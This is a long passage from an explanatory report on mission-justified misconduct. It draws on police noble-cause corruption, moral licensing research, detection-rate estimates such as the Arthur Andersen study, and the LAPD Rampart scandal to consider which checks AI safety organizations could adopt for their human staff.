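# Institutional checks on mission-justified misconduct: what the evidence shows and what AI safety organizations could adopt

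## What mission-justified misconduct is and why ordinary controls miss it

Mission-justified misconduct is the breaking of a law, rule or duty by someone who believes that their organization's cause warrants it. Examples include a detective who lies in court to convict a suspect they think is guilty, and a charity worker who falsifies accounts to keep a clinic open. Much of the research concerns the police, where the problem is called noble cause corruption, but it can arise wherever staff care strongly about their organization's purpose. That includes the companies that develop the most capable AI models (frontier labs) and the nonprofits that work on AI safety, where many people think that a great many lives may depend on their work. Holding that belief is not evidence of wrongdoing, but it does affect which controls are likely to work.

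The justification separates this conduct from misconduct for gain. *Noble Cause Corruption and Police Ethic* (Harrison, 1999) describes officers who corrupt the public trust "not for personal gain or revenge" but out of a noble sentiment. In practice, the motives often mix. *Police Perjury* (Foley, 2000) recounts a New York officer's testimony that police added drugs to what a dealer was carrying, which turned a misdemeanor into a felony. The felony arrest also counted for more toward promotion, so an officer could sincerely believe in the cause and also benefit personally.

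Mission-justified misconduct differs from both honest error and open civil disobedience. A person who has misread a rule will usually comply once someone explains it, but a detective who lies under oath already knows the rule. A protester who breaks a law in public and accepts the legal consequences leaves others to judge the act, whereas the detective hides the lie from the court, so the court cannot judge it.

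### The Dirty Harry problem and noble cause corruption

Klockars (1980) gave the standard statement of the moral problem in *The Dirty Harry Problem*, named after the 1971 film in which a detective tortures a kidnapper to learn where the victim is. The problem arises when only a "dirty" means will achieve an urgent and unquestionably good end. Klockars argued that an officer in that position does wrong whether they use the dirty means, try a milder one that fails, or walk away. He warned that officers who think they have escaped the dilemma lose their sense of moral proportion, stop caring, turn cynical, or use dirty means too readily and too crudely. His remedy was to punish both the officers who use such means and the agency that endorses them.

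Those conditions are strict, and ordinary police cases seldom seem to meet them. *An Exploratory Study of Noble Cause Corruption* (Merrington, Lauchs and colleagues, 2014) analysed what five Sydney officers told the Wood Royal Commission, a 1994–1997 public inquiry into police corruption in New South Wales. The officers described planting drugs on dealers and inventing confessions, and said they did this mostly in minor matters. One of them had not needed to falsify evidence while working in a drug unit that had telephone intercepts and video surveillance. Other means would therefore have worked, but badly equipped units lacked them, and the officers treated falsifying evidence as a necessity.

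*Police Ethics* (Crank and Caldero, 2000) moved the discussion from the single dilemma to the organization. It defined noble cause corruption as corruption committed in the name of good ends. In the fourth edition, Caldero, Dailey and Withrow (2018) describe the cause as a commitment to "doing something about bad people" and argue that officers bring it with them to the job. Police departments hire for it, they say, through selection procedures that favor recruits whose values already fit. If they are right, the colleagues who might object to a breach were selected for the same values as the person who commits it. The empirical support is thin, though. When Crank, Flaherty and Giacomazzi (2007) surveyed deputies in one western US sheriff's office for *The Noble Cause*, they knew of no earlier systematic study. Their twelve survey items split into three factors, and they found no link between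 these measures and crime.

The best-documented example is false testimony about searches. The exclusionary rule bars American courts from admitting evidence that police obtained through an unconstitutional search. Suppose an officer searches someone on a hunch, without legal grounds, and finds drugs. Telling the truth would lose the case, so the officer falsely testifies to seeing a bulge in the suspect's pocket, or drugs in plain view. Officers described these stories to the Mollen Commission, which investigated corruption in the New York City police in the early 1990s, and called the practice "testilying".

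Slobogin (1996), in *Testilying*, argued that police perjury persists, even in public and in front of an opposing lawyer, because officers expect to get away with it. The people placed to catch them sympathize or look away. Prosecutors need good relations with the police and tend to share their view of the defendant, and judges dislike calling an officer a liar. Slobogin cited a Chicago survey of prosecutors, defense lawyers and judges, in which 93 percent said that prosecutors know or have reason to know of fabricated evidence at suppression hearings at least some of the time, and 29 percent did not regard lying at such a hearing as perjury. The survey had only 27 to 41 respondents per question, and it measured respondents' beliefs, not the number of lies. Most evidence in this field has that second limit because the misconduct is hidden. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank,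 still described such lies as common and rarely punished.

People can still approve of misconduct after it is exposed. A Los Angeles detective testified in 1995 that two murder defendants had signed certain statements, but the detective had written and signed them alone. According to Foley, a police review board called this a "mistake of the mind, not a mistake of the heart".

The Sydney testimony shows how noble cause corruption undermines routine supervision. As Merrington and colleagues point out, it looks to a supervisor like good police work, with dealers arrested and confessions obtained. Officers who would not support it expected ostracism. Officers regarded internal investigators as the enemy and warned one another of pending inquiries with the code phrase "whale in the bay". The witnesses were cooperating and explaining their own misconduct, so their accounts of their motives deserve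 some suspicion, but their accounts of how they avoided detection are more credible because they were unflattering.

### Moral licensing

Some psychologists have proposed that people tend to allow themselves a wrong after doing, or being credited with, something good. This tendency, called moral licensing, would make people in worthy organizations especially prone to misconduct. In the original demonstration, from 2001, participants who had first chosen a Black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a white applicant for another. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken and colleagues, 2015), the first meta-analysis, put the average effect at a modest 0.31 standard deviations and found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, which suggests publication bias. In *Moral Licensing* (2024), Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues drew studies at random from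 the literature and repeated them online with samples two and a half times as large. Licensing appeared in 73 percent of the original findings but 8 percent of the replications, and 20 percent of the replications showed the opposite, good behavior followed by more good behavior.

*Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. It pools 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and separates those in which someone watched the participant from those in which nobody did. After correction for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 standard deviations under observation and about zero without it. The evidence favored an effect under observation by roughly nine to one, and favored no effect without observation by a similar ratio. On this reading, people license themselves in front of an audience that has already seen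 them do good, and online replications remove that audience. That would matter in a close-knit organization. But the observed group contained only 11 effects from 546 participants, and studies in this literature measure outcomes such as small donations and hypothetical hiring choices. Moral licensing is therefore a weaker basis for policy than the case record, which concerns real organizations and serious breaches. The checks that suit mission-driven staff would be worth having even if the effect did not exist.

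### Why the same penalty deters one person and not another

In the simplest model of deterrence, a person breaks a rule only if the expected gain exceeds the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty. The amounts below are invented, and all are in dollars so that the two cases can be compared. One employee is thinking of stealing $50,000. Another believes that breaking a rule will save 100 lives, and values each at $1 million.

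| | Private gain | Believed mission |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit the person expects | $50,000 | $100 million |
| Probability of detection | 20% | 20% |
| Penalty if caught (job, reputation, prison) | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected penalty | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Penalty needed to deter at 20% detection | over $250,000 | over $500 million |

The thief stays honest because the expected penalty is twice what the theft would bring, but for the believer it is only a thousandth of the expected good. Raising the penalty cannot close that gap, since a person has only one career and one lifetime to lose. Certain detection would not close it either if the penalty stayed at $500,000. Even someone who gives the plan only a one percent chance of saving those lives still expects $1 million of good, twice the full penalty.

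People do not actually make this calculation, and most causes do not involve 100 lives per decision. An ordinary penalty may well be enough where people believe the stakes are small, as in a petty drug case. The calculation matters most where they believe the stakes are enormous. It also overstates the deterrent effect, because it assumes that the believer sees the same risk as the thief. Someone surrounded by sympathetic colleagues will expect a lower chance of exposure and a milder punishment.

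The believer supplies the largest number in the table, the $100 million, and nobody else has examined it. Police who are sure of a suspect's guilt are sometimes wrong. Foley cites four men in Cook County, Illinois, who each served eighteen years for a double murder they did not commit, after the sheriff's office fabricated evidence. A colleague or board member can test the $100 million figure, on which the whole decision rests, by asking how anyone knows that the act will save 100 lives.

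Detection can deter misconduct that punishment cannot when exposure damages the cause itself. For example, courts set aside 125 sentences after officers in one Manhattan precinct, some of whom had also robbed drug dealers, turned out to have committed perjury. Suppose that exposure cancels the believer's $100 million of good and does another $100 million of harm to the mission. The breach is then no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches about 50 percent. Doubling the personal penalty to $1 million lowers that threshold only from 49.9 to 49.8 percent. This person's decision therefore depends far more on the chance of exposure than on the size of the fine, provided that exposure comes while the result is still reversible.

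Detecting misconduct early also prevents later breaches. If each breach has a 2 percent chance of being detected, the first one detected will be a person's 50th on average; at 20 percent, it will be the fifth. Slobogin describes a Massachusetts case in which 31 search warrants in ten months relied on an informant called "John," who the court concluded had probably never existed.

Refusal and interruption can prevent a breach even when the believer still calculates that it is worthwhile. If colleagues or systems block nine attempts in ten, the person in the example still expects $10 million of good and will still try, but only one attempt in ten succeeds. The Sydney officers, for example, used to question suspects without the required caution and claim afterwards that they had given one. A rule that police must record interviews electronically ended that claim, but some officers moved the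 improper questioning to a chat before the recording began.

Punishment can still deter the colleagues whose help a breach requires and who may be less convinced that it is justified. Punishing the agency as well as the officer, as Klockars proposes, also gives managers a reason to look for misconduct. But Merrington and colleagues doubt that penalties or investigations will stop noble cause corruption, and they have more confidence in leadership, better equipment and long-term rewards for honest work. Their doubt about investigations rests on testimony that the investigating units shared the police culture and leaked information. That is a much stronger objection to detection by insiders than to detection in general.

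### Five kinds of check

A check is any arrangement that lets someone other than the actor prevent, detect or stop misconduct. The chain of command may not supply one. Supervision failed in the Los Angeles police's Rampart anti-gang unit, and in the CIA's interrogation program after 2001 senior officials and lawyers had given their approval. Other arrangements try to bring in someone with less reason to go along:

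- Boards and outside ties give the power to refuse to people whose jobs and friendships do not depend on those who are asking.
- Audits let outsiders compare records and conduct with a stated standard.
- Reporting channels carry what a worried colleague knows past a supervisor who may share the justification, to someone able to act.
- Rotation and compulsory leave put a new person at the desk, who sees the files and habits that the usual occupant has kept private.
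- Rules and training settle in advance what the cause does not excuse, so that a colleague can refuse without first winning an argument about the stakes.

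## How to judge whether a check works

Comparing the number of recorded cases before and after a check is introduced is a poor way to judge whether it works, though boards often do this. The number of cases equals the amount of misconduct multiplied by the detection rate, which is the share of misconduct that comes to light. A good check lowers the number of cases by reducing misconduct, but also raises it by increasing the detection rate.

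Suppose an organization has 20 violations a year and detects 20 percent of them. The table compares a successful reform with a change of management that leaves staff afraid to speak up. All the figures are invented.

| | Before | Successful reform | Staff afraid to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 20 | 12 | 30 |
| Detection rate | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Recorded cases | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Undetected violations | 16 | 6 | 27 |

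After the successful reform, misconduct falls by 40 percent but recorded cases rise by half, because the detection rate is 2.5 times what it was (2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5). The frightened organization has the fewest recorded cases and the most misconduct. A rise in hotline calls is ambiguous too, because it can come from more misconduct or from people reporting a larger share of it.

The US military has faced this problem with sexual assault, a different kind of misconduct but one for which it can compare official reports with incidents estimated from a confidential survey. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2018 (FY18) Annual Report on Sexual Assault in the Military* (2019) estimated that about one in three victims reported, more than four times the share ten years earlier. Reports could therefore have risen steeply with no increase in assaults, and officials had long attributed the rise to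 victims being more comfortable coming forward. That explanation failed for 2021, when the survey showed more assaults and less reporting, according to Army Times' *The military's sexual assault problem is only getting worse* (2022).

The newest figures, in the Department of War's *Annual Report on Sexual Assault in the Military Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), look better. The estimated number of active-duty victims fell from 29,061 in 2023 to 20,492 in 2025, while the share who reported rose from 25 to 33 percent. Because these changes nearly cancel out, the official count of reports fell only from roughly 7,300 to 6,843. The department says it wants the survey estimate to fall and the reporting share to rise, which are sensible targets wherever victims can answer a survey. But mission-justified misconduct often has no such victim, since a regulator who receives a false report, for example, may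 never learn that it was false.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

Even a correct count of violations would not show that the check caused the change. Organizations often adopt checks because something has gone wrong. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Citizen Complaints about Police Use of Force, 2002* reports that large US city police departments with a civilian complaint review board received 11.9 complaints about force per 100 officers, compared with 6.6 in those without one. A board may encourage people to complain, or cities with more violent police may be more likely to create a board. The two rates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

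A reform can also look effective because of when it was introduced. A department that acts when its problems are at their worst will probably look better a year later whatever it does. *Literature review* (Newburn, 2015), a survey of research on police corruption, found that much of the research comes from places that had serious corruption followed by major inquiries, and that the resulting changes often had only a short-term impact.

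Selection can work in the other direction, when sound organizations get the stricter check. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, all its clients had to find new auditors. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) reports that among Andersen's small clients that moved to one of the four largest remaining firms, 6.2 percent received a formal warning that they might not survive, compared with 14.5 percent of those firms' other small clients. Andersen's small clients were probably no healthier than average, so the big firms probably accepted only the best of them. Across all auditors, Dyck and colleagues found that misconduct surfaced more often among Andersen's former small clients than among similar companies.

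Serious events are also rare. In the same study's main sample of 2,757 large companies, auditors exposed only 21 frauds in about two years. A single organization will have far fewer cases. If a serious breach comes to light once in ten years on average, there is a 61 percent chance that none will surface in five years, even if a new check does nothing. Discovery can also be slow. In the three company datasets used in *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025), regulators announced only 30 percent of frauds in the year they happened. Cases that surface just after a reform may therefore predate it, so an evaluator should sort them by when the misconduct occurred.

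Checks are also hard to judge because misconduct can move to places or methods that nobody is watching, which is called displacement. In 1990 the Philippine government tightened a rule that had exempted import shipments worth less than $5,000 from inspection. Importers had been splitting shipments to stay under the limit. Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, compared imports from countries covered by the inspection program with imports from other countries. Use of the loophole fell, but importers rerouted goods through duty-exempt export zones. The rerouted goods amounted to 2.7 percent of all imports from the inspected countries. Yang could not rule out that total duty avoidance had stayed the same.

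Displacement can also affect people who are not stealing anything. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) found that after being audited, public bodies in Chile bought less through open auctions and more through direct contracts with a chosen supplier. Auditors ran more than twice as many checks on auctions as on direct contracts and detected twice as many infractions, so officials had a reason to avoid the more transparent procedure.

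Some checks still produce a net gain. Yang found in *Integrity for Hire* (2008) that countries collected much more import duty after hiring private firms to inspect imports, with no comparable change in other taxes. But the effect seems to depend on the country. Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga estimated in *Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption* that such inspections reduced fraud in the Philippines, increased it in Argentina and made no significant difference in Indonesia. Anyone evaluating a check should list beforehand the ways people are likely to get around it, and measure those too.

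Asking people about their own misconduct is seldom a reliable way to measure it. Newburn notes that police officers' unwillingness to disclose misconduct is well documented. Researchers have instead asked officers how serious they consider hypothetical violations, and one study gave 11 scenarios to 3,235 officers. The answers show whether officers know and support the rules, not whether they follow them. Surveys of victims don't depend on offenders' disclosures, but the questions must stay the same for results to be comparable over time. The US military rewrote its measure of sexual assault in 2021 and does not compare estimates from the new measure with earlier ones.

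### Measuring what nobody reports

The most reliable approach is to assign a check at random and measure misconduct without relying on the people being checked or the people running the check. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, did both in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads. Some villages, chosen at random, learned that government auditors would definitely examine their project, while the others kept the usual chance of about 4 percent. After construction, engineers dug core samples from the roads to estimate the materials used, and surveyors checked local prices and wages. Olken compared the estimated cost with what each village reported spending. To allow for honest waste, the team also built test roads and measured how much material was lost.

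On average, 24 percent of spending was missing, and guaranteeing an audit reduced that figure by about eight percentage points. The auditors' own findings would have been a poor substitute for the core samples, because the problems they reported in 90 percent of the villages they visited were mostly procedural, such as incomplete receipts. The audits also displaced some misconduct into hiring. In audited villages, relatives of the project head became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and the auditors did not examine family ties.

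When nobody can assign a check at random, researchers may be able to use a natural experiment, an event or rule that exposes similar organizations to different treatment for reasons unrelated to their conduct. The Chilean study used one. The national comptroller scored public bodies by importance and audited more of those above certain cutoffs, and the bodies did not know the score existed. Gerardino and colleagues compared bodies just above a cutoff with bodies just below it, which should otherwise have been alike.

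A small organization without a large sample or a cutoff to study can still test part of its own detection rate by planting harmless errors. If it plants ten false invoices and the finance team catches four, its detection rate is around 40 percent. Ten trials give only a rough estimate, and it applies only to errors like those planted.

### The Arthur Andersen estimate

Dyck and colleagues used Andersen's collapse to estimate the detection rate for corporate fraud. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed US companies in 2001, including the energy company Enron. When Enron's accounting scandal broke late that year, Andersen's other clients came under suspicion. Their new auditors were afraid of missing a fraud, and journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) had reason to look for similar frauds at these companies. Companies with other auditors received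 less scrutiny.

In any group of companies, the share caught equals the share committing fraud multiplied by the detection rate. Suppose that fraud was equally common in both groups, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's former clients. Then:

normal detection rate = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

For example, if fraud was detected at 1 percent of other companies and 3 percent of former Andersen clients, the normal detection rate would be one-third.

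The study covered 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. It counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and surfaced by the end of 2003. Because nobody had foreseen the collapse, the later scrutiny could not have deterred these frauds.

| Measure of misconduct | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 29% |
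| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 34% |
| All securities fraud lawsuits that passed the filters | 47% |
| Enforcement actions by the US markets regulator | 52% |

A new auditor is well placed to find false accounts but not, say, a secret price-fixing deal. Dyck and colleagues therefore took their best estimate of the detection rate, 33 percent (95 percent confidence interval 24 to 45 percent), from the first two rows. In an average year, 3.4 percent of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33 gives a true figure of about 10 percent (interval 7 to 14 percent).

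Good evidence supports the assumption that fraud was equally common in both groups. Andersen's clients were not significantly more suspect than other companies on any of eight measures for 1998–2000. Auditors had exposed fraud at 1.9 percent of Andersen's clients and 2.0 percent of the other companies. The groups also did not differ significantly in 2004–2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, although the estimate for lawsuits was imprecise.

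The assumption that all fraud at Andersen's former clients surfaced is surely too strong. By one estimate, about a quarter of them kept the same audit partner, who had moved to another firm. If some fraud there stayed hidden, the normal detection rate must be below one-third, which is why Dyck and colleagues call their figure an upper bound. But their figure could be too low if nervous new auditors demanded corrections that others would have let pass. The 10 percent figure is less certain than the detection rate because it applies a detection rate for accounting fraud to a broader class of lawsuits. Using the lawsuits' own detection rate of 47 percent would lower it to about 7 percent. The lawsuits were also settled, so no court had established intent.

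Statistical models can also estimate hidden misconduct, but their results depend heavily on the modeler's assumptions. *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct* (2014) assumed a discovery rate of 30 percent and concluded that no more than 15 percent of firms were committing misconduct. That assumption, together with a cap on how likely any one firm was to cheat, largely determined the result. The paper gives the same warning about an earlier estimate based on Andersen's collapse. Unlike such a model, the collapse provides outside evidence about detection, but that evidence depends on the assumption that nearly all misconduct was exposed.

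*Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) presents a newer model, which estimated that 14 percent of fraudulent firms in a sample of 550 had escaped detection, with a range of 3 to 28 percent. The model's ranking of firms by risk was more certain than this estimate, so models like it are more useful for deciding whom to audit next than for proving that past audits worked. The estimated share missed was 14 percent in this setting and two-thirds in another, which is also a reason not to use a detection rate from elsewhere.

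### Does evidence about theft apply to misconduct for a cause?

Almost all the stronger evidence concerns people who were enriching themselves or their companies. Newburn reports a disagreement about whether that matters. The criminologist Kutnjak Ivković leaves noble cause corruption out of the definition of police corruption, arguing in part that it has different causes and needs different controls. Newburn finds this unconvincing and sees a very large overlap between the two kinds of corruption in practice. Research has done little to settle the question. For example, ten of the 11 cases in the scenario survey of 3,235 officers involved personal gain.

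Whether evidence about self-interested misconduct carries over to mission-justified misconduct probably depends on how a check works. Motive doesn't affect how the odds of detection are calculated, or whether a check can block an act or uncover its traces. Auditors can use a core sample to find that gravel is missing whether an official sold it or gave it to a clinic. Evidence about deterrence is less likely to carry over, because deterrence depends on what people fear. In Indonesia prosecutions were rare, but the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, and the audits had the most effect where the village head would soon face reelection. Chilean procurement officers thought legal penalties fairly unlikely, but 73 percent considered the overall consequences of an infraction, including harm to their career and reputation, at least as bad as losing 5 percent of the next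 year's income.

This kind of shame requires a disapproving audience. Villagers have reason to disapprove of theft from their road project because it hurts them, but colleagues who share a cause may admire someone who breaks a rule for it. A check that deters theft through embarrassment could fail completely in such a group unless the findings also go to outsiders.

The transfer can fail in other ways. Theft leaves a gap between money spent and goods delivered, but a false statement about why an officer searched someone may leave nothing to measure. Andersen's former clients faced investors and auditors who stood to gain from finding fraud or suffer from missing it, but few people have a comparable stake in exposing a small nonprofit. Displacement may also be worse. Yang found more of it for goods with higher tariffs and larger import volumes, where enforcement threatened more profit. By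 analogy, someone who believes lives are at stake will go to greater trouble to get around a check.

### Grading the evidence

Four labels are enough to show how well a study supports the claim that a check changed conduct.

| Grade | What it means | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized | Chance decides who gets the check | Olken on village roads | Rare, and usually about theft |
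| Natural experiment | An outside event or rule decides | Dyck and colleagues on Andersen | The groups may differ in hidden ways |
| Correlation | Organizations with and without the check differ in outcome | Bureau of Justice Statistics on review boards | Selection may explain the difference |
| Case inquiry | Investigators reconstruct one failure in detail | The Wood Royal Commission on the Sydney police | No comparison, and failures attract the inquiries |

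The grades rank evidence from strongest to weakest only by how well it shows cause and effect. A case inquiry can still be the best source on how a check failed, because investigators can read internal memos and question witnesses under oath. Case inquiries are also the main source on mission-justified misconduct. A recommendation is best supported when a randomized study or natural experiment shows that a check works on self-interested people, and case inquiries show that people acting for a cause got away with misconduct where that check was missing.

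## When an elite unit escapes supervision: the LAPD Rampart scandal

In the late 1990s an anti-gang unit of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) turned out to have beaten suspects, planted evidence and lied in court. The unit, called CRASH (Community Resources Against Street Hoodlums), worked in Rampart, a crowded district near downtown that was home to some of the city's most violent gangs. Other districts had CRASH units too. Rampart's had up to 24 officers, usually under one or two sergeants.

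### How the misconduct came to light

Three crimes within four months, all described in LAPD's *Board of Inquiry into the Rampart Area Corruption Incident* (2000), led investigators to the unit. In November 1997 robbers took $722,000 from a bank. Detectives noticed that an employee had ordered that exact sum the day before. The employee's boyfriend was David Mack, a police officer who had once worked in Rampart. In February 1998 a CRASH officer, Brian Hewitt, choked and beat a handcuffed man who would not give information about gangs, until the man vomited blood. Colleagues released the man without reporting the beating, but he went to a hospital and the department learned of his allegations. Four days after the beating, Rafael Perez, a CRASH officer and close friend of Mack, stole three kilograms of cocaine from the department's property store.

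Rampart's supervisors uncovered none of this. Each crime left evidence outside the unit's control: a bank's cash order, a hospital patient, and items missing from another division's store. According to Salon's *L.A. confidential* (2000), the detective who investigated the beating then found that CRASH officers were routinely detaining and intimidating people, and sometimes assaulting them.

Most of the later revelations came from Perez, who pleaded guilty to the cocaine theft and gave information in return for a shorter sentence, according to the US Office of Justice Programs. He disclosed that he and a partner had shot an unarmed 19-year-old, Javier Ovando, and planted a rifle on him. The shooting paralyzed Ovando for life. He had no criminal record, but a court sentenced him to 23 years in prison on charges of attacking the officers. The city later paid him $15 million, and by 2005 it expected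 to pay about $70 million in total to settle Rampart lawsuits.

*An Independent Analysis of the Los Angeles Police Department's Board of Inquiry* (Chemerinsky, 2001) reports that courts had overturned about 100 convictions by September 2000. About 3,000 more cases needed review, five officers faced criminal charges and 70 faced discipline. The full extent of the misconduct is unknown. The Los Angeles Times (2006) reported that a later review panel had concluded the department never designed investigations "capable of determining the true extent of corruption". The City Council had twice rejected calls for an independent investigation.

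### Was it a noble cause case?

The Rampart misconduct was only partly noble cause corruption. Stealing cocaine and robbing a bank do nothing to reduce gang crime. The beating was closer to noble cause corruption because Hewitt wanted information about gangs. Planting evidence on people whom officers believed to be dangerous was also closer. The rifle planted on Ovando is harder to classify because its immediate purpose was to protect the officers who had shot him.

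Perez told the court at sentencing that an us-against-them outlook had taken over and the ends had come to justify the means. He was a thief asking for leniency, so he had an obvious reason to say this, but other witnesses described a similar outlook. Supervisors told the LAPD board that Rampart officers believed they were in a life-and-death struggle with the gangs, and one sergeant thought CRASH had developed a "gunfighter attitude". Bernard Parks, the police chief, wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *'Our Failure . . . Created the Opportunity for Cancer to Grow'* of a mindset in which the ends justify the means.

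Rampart is therefore best read as a mix of mission-justified misconduct and theft, in which the shared mission helped protect officers who were also stealing. The two kinds of misconduct probably reinforced each other. An officer who has kept quiet about a planted gun cannot easily report missing drugs, because the thief can expose the earlier cover-up.

### How supervision lapsed

The unit gained its freedom because it seemed to get results. The Rampart Independent Review Panel, which the city's civilian Police Commission set up, reported that gang-related crimes in the district fell from 1,171 in 1992 to 464 in 1999, a 60 percent drop. Crime was also falling across Los Angeles, though less steeply, so the figures do not show that CRASH's methods worked. Still, when a sergeant raised concerns about the unit's attitude, a captain under pressure replied, "Leave it alone. They [CRASH] are keeping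 the stats down."

CRASH also had a large say in who joined. Several supervisors said that a newcomer needed a sponsor in the unit, who then worked alongside the recruit for the first few months. Others denied that members controlled selection. But when a captain turned down one candidate in the early 1990s, the supervisor running the unit threatened to quit, and the captain gave way. Members had their own booking bench and their own patch, a skull with the "dead man's hand" of aces and eights. When they needed a supervisor at a scene, they asked for one from CRASH. If a patrol sergeant came instead, they said they no longer needed help, and patrol supervisors learned to stay away.

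Three reorganizations in 1995 then unintentionally removed most of the remaining supervision. In January, patrol officers moved to three 12-hour shifts a week. CRASH stayed on the old five-day schedule, so many experienced officers and sergeants left it for patrol. In April, Rampart's detectives moved to an office building three miles from the overcrowded station. The patrol captain insisted on keeping CRASH at the main station, in a room across from the captain's office, but transferred out in mid-1995. Under a successor who was a weaker manager, CRASH soon moved to the detectives' building. Senior managers worked days while CRASH worked nights. Few patrol supervisors had the key to the building's parking lot, and a lieutenant told one sergeant who lacked it that he "had no business going" there.

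At one point a single sergeant was responsible for the fieldwork and paperwork of more than twenty officers. Officers began printing or signing the sergeant's name on arrest reports and booking approvals. The unit's detectives knew about this, and said the captain knew the sergeant was overstretched. Elsewhere in Rampart the signatures were genuine but were weak evidence of review. Commanding officers initialed 98 percent of the 1,644 watch commanders' logs that the board sampled and wrote a comment on 23 percent.

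Supervisors who looked closely faced retaliation. In 1992 a patrol supervisor found the whole CRASH unit playing cards and working out when it should have been on the streets, and reported it. Two days later someone slashed the tires on the supervisor's own car, then slashed the replacements. Another supervisor checked two months of time records and found more than 500 missing slips for time off. Colleagues shunned that supervisor, someone put up an obscene picture, and the captain refused to let the audit cover a full year. Commands mostly audited themselves, and the LAPD board concluded that these self-audits rarely produced meaningful data.

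Complaints from the public could have bypassed all of these people, but they were ineffective too. Some complainants signed a form saying they had no complaint. Many residents were undocumented immigrants who feared deportation and never complained. One case from 1995 contained 47 allegations against CRASH officers. Rampart had two weeks left to decide it before a one-year legal deadline, missed the deadline, and then spent 18 months debating how to classify each allegation. In March 1998 the department upheld allegations against five officers, but by then it could do no more than reprimand them. Pages of the file later went missing, so the case never appeared on the officers' records.

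Outside institutions did not make up for the missing supervision. CRASH officers often arrested people in their homes without the warrant that California law required, and recorded this in their reports. Prosecutors filed most of the cases anyway. The deputy chief above Rampart oversaw about 1,500 employees with only a handful of staff. He knew the district's history but thought other districts were at greater risk.

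In 1986 the department had tried to fix Rampart's problems by transferring out a large group of officers who were using force without reporting it and claimed to be too busy to follow the rules. Less than ten years later, the same excuse was common there again.

### What the inquiries blamed

Parks's board concluded that "a few individuals" had chosen to commit misconduct and that weak oversight had given them the opportunity. The department repeated that judgment in its press release, *Board of Inquiry* (2000). The board made 108 recommendations, most of them about screening, supervision, audits and training within the existing structure.

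The law professor Erwin Chemerinsky wrote an independent analysis at the police union's request but declined its money. He agreed with most of the board's 108 recommendations, but objected that it had hardly criticized the chief, the command staff or the Police Commission, had proposed no change to how the department was governed, and had assumed that the problem was small. The board had looked for misconduct in other units by reading their arrest reports, but Chemerinsky pointed out that these would not usually reveal illegal conduct by the officers who wrote them.

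The Independent Review Panel reached a similar diagnosis in November 2000. According to Frontline's *Official Reports & Reviews on the Rampart Scandal*, the panel found that the mayor's office had undermined the Police Commission and that the department had hindered its own inspector general by not cooperating with requests for information. It also found a code of silence throughout the department. When the board had asked Rampart's supervisors about such a code, none of them recognized one. The board could interview only about half of those who had worked there, and those it could not interview included people who faced discipline.

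The structural diagnosis is stronger, and the board's own report contains much of the evidence for it. A few bad individuals could not have moved the unit to another building, let a legal deadline pass or stopped an audit. The board also lacked formal independence. Its members were LAPD managers who reported to Chief Parks, and he had been in charge of internal affairs during the worst of the misconduct, as FindLaw's *The LAPD Scandal* noted. But the critics were not entirely independent of one another. Connie Rice, a civil rights lawyer who worked on Chemerinsky's analysis, later chaired the 2006 panel.

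### The consent decree

In May 2000 the US Justice Department announced that it had enough evidence to sue Los Angeles over a pattern of police misconduct. The city instead agreed to a consent decree, which took effect in June 2001. The decree's main controls addressed specific failures at Rampart, but each left a gap.

| Control | Failure it addressed | Gap that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of about three years on a gang-unit tour | Long-serving members set the unit's habits | Members who stay can pass the habits on |
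| Selection rules covering experience and past complaints | Members sponsored their own recruits | The rules depend on complete complaint records |
| Regular audits, including undercover tests of officers | Commands audited themselves | The auditors still worked for the department |
| TEAMS II, a database that flags officers with unusual records | Nobody put complaints, force and car chases together | It contains only what someone has recorded |
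| An independent monitor reporting to a federal judge | City oversight bodies were weak | The monitor leaves when the decree ends |

The decree also required hundreds of gang and narcotics officers to disclose their finances. Those disclosures might have exposed Perez, but they would not reveal an officer who planted evidence and made no money from it.

Complying with the decree was expensive and slow. *LAPD – Consent Decree*, a summary held by a California university library, lists a deputy chief, 187 officers and 112 civilians working on compliance, about 2 percent of a workforce of roughly 13,000, with a projected budget of $55 million for 2008. The decree was to last at least five years, but a court extended it in 2006 and began a transition out of it only in 2009. *What Happens When Police Are Forced to Reform?* (Kelly, Childress and Rich, 2015) reported that Detroit's reforms took 11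 years and eight police chiefs.

The decree could do little about one weakness in the disciplinary process. The city charter lets officers facing serious discipline take their case to a Board of Rights, and the chief cannot impose a harsher penalty than the board recommends. At the time, each board consisted of two senior officers and a civilian. *Towards Accountability* (Ochoa 2018), a report for the American Civil Liberties Union and two local campaign groups, found that these boards had reinstated officers in 51 percent of the cases in which the department wanted to dismiss them. Some of those reversals may have been correct, but a supervisor who expects to lose half the time has less reason to bring a case.

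### What the Harvard study found

*Policing Los Angeles Under a Consent Decree* (Stone, Foglesong and Cole, 2009) is the most thorough evaluation. The Harvard researchers spent hundreds of hours watching officers work and analyzed records of crime, stops, arrests, complaints and force. They also surveyed residents, officers and people the LAPD had recently arrested.

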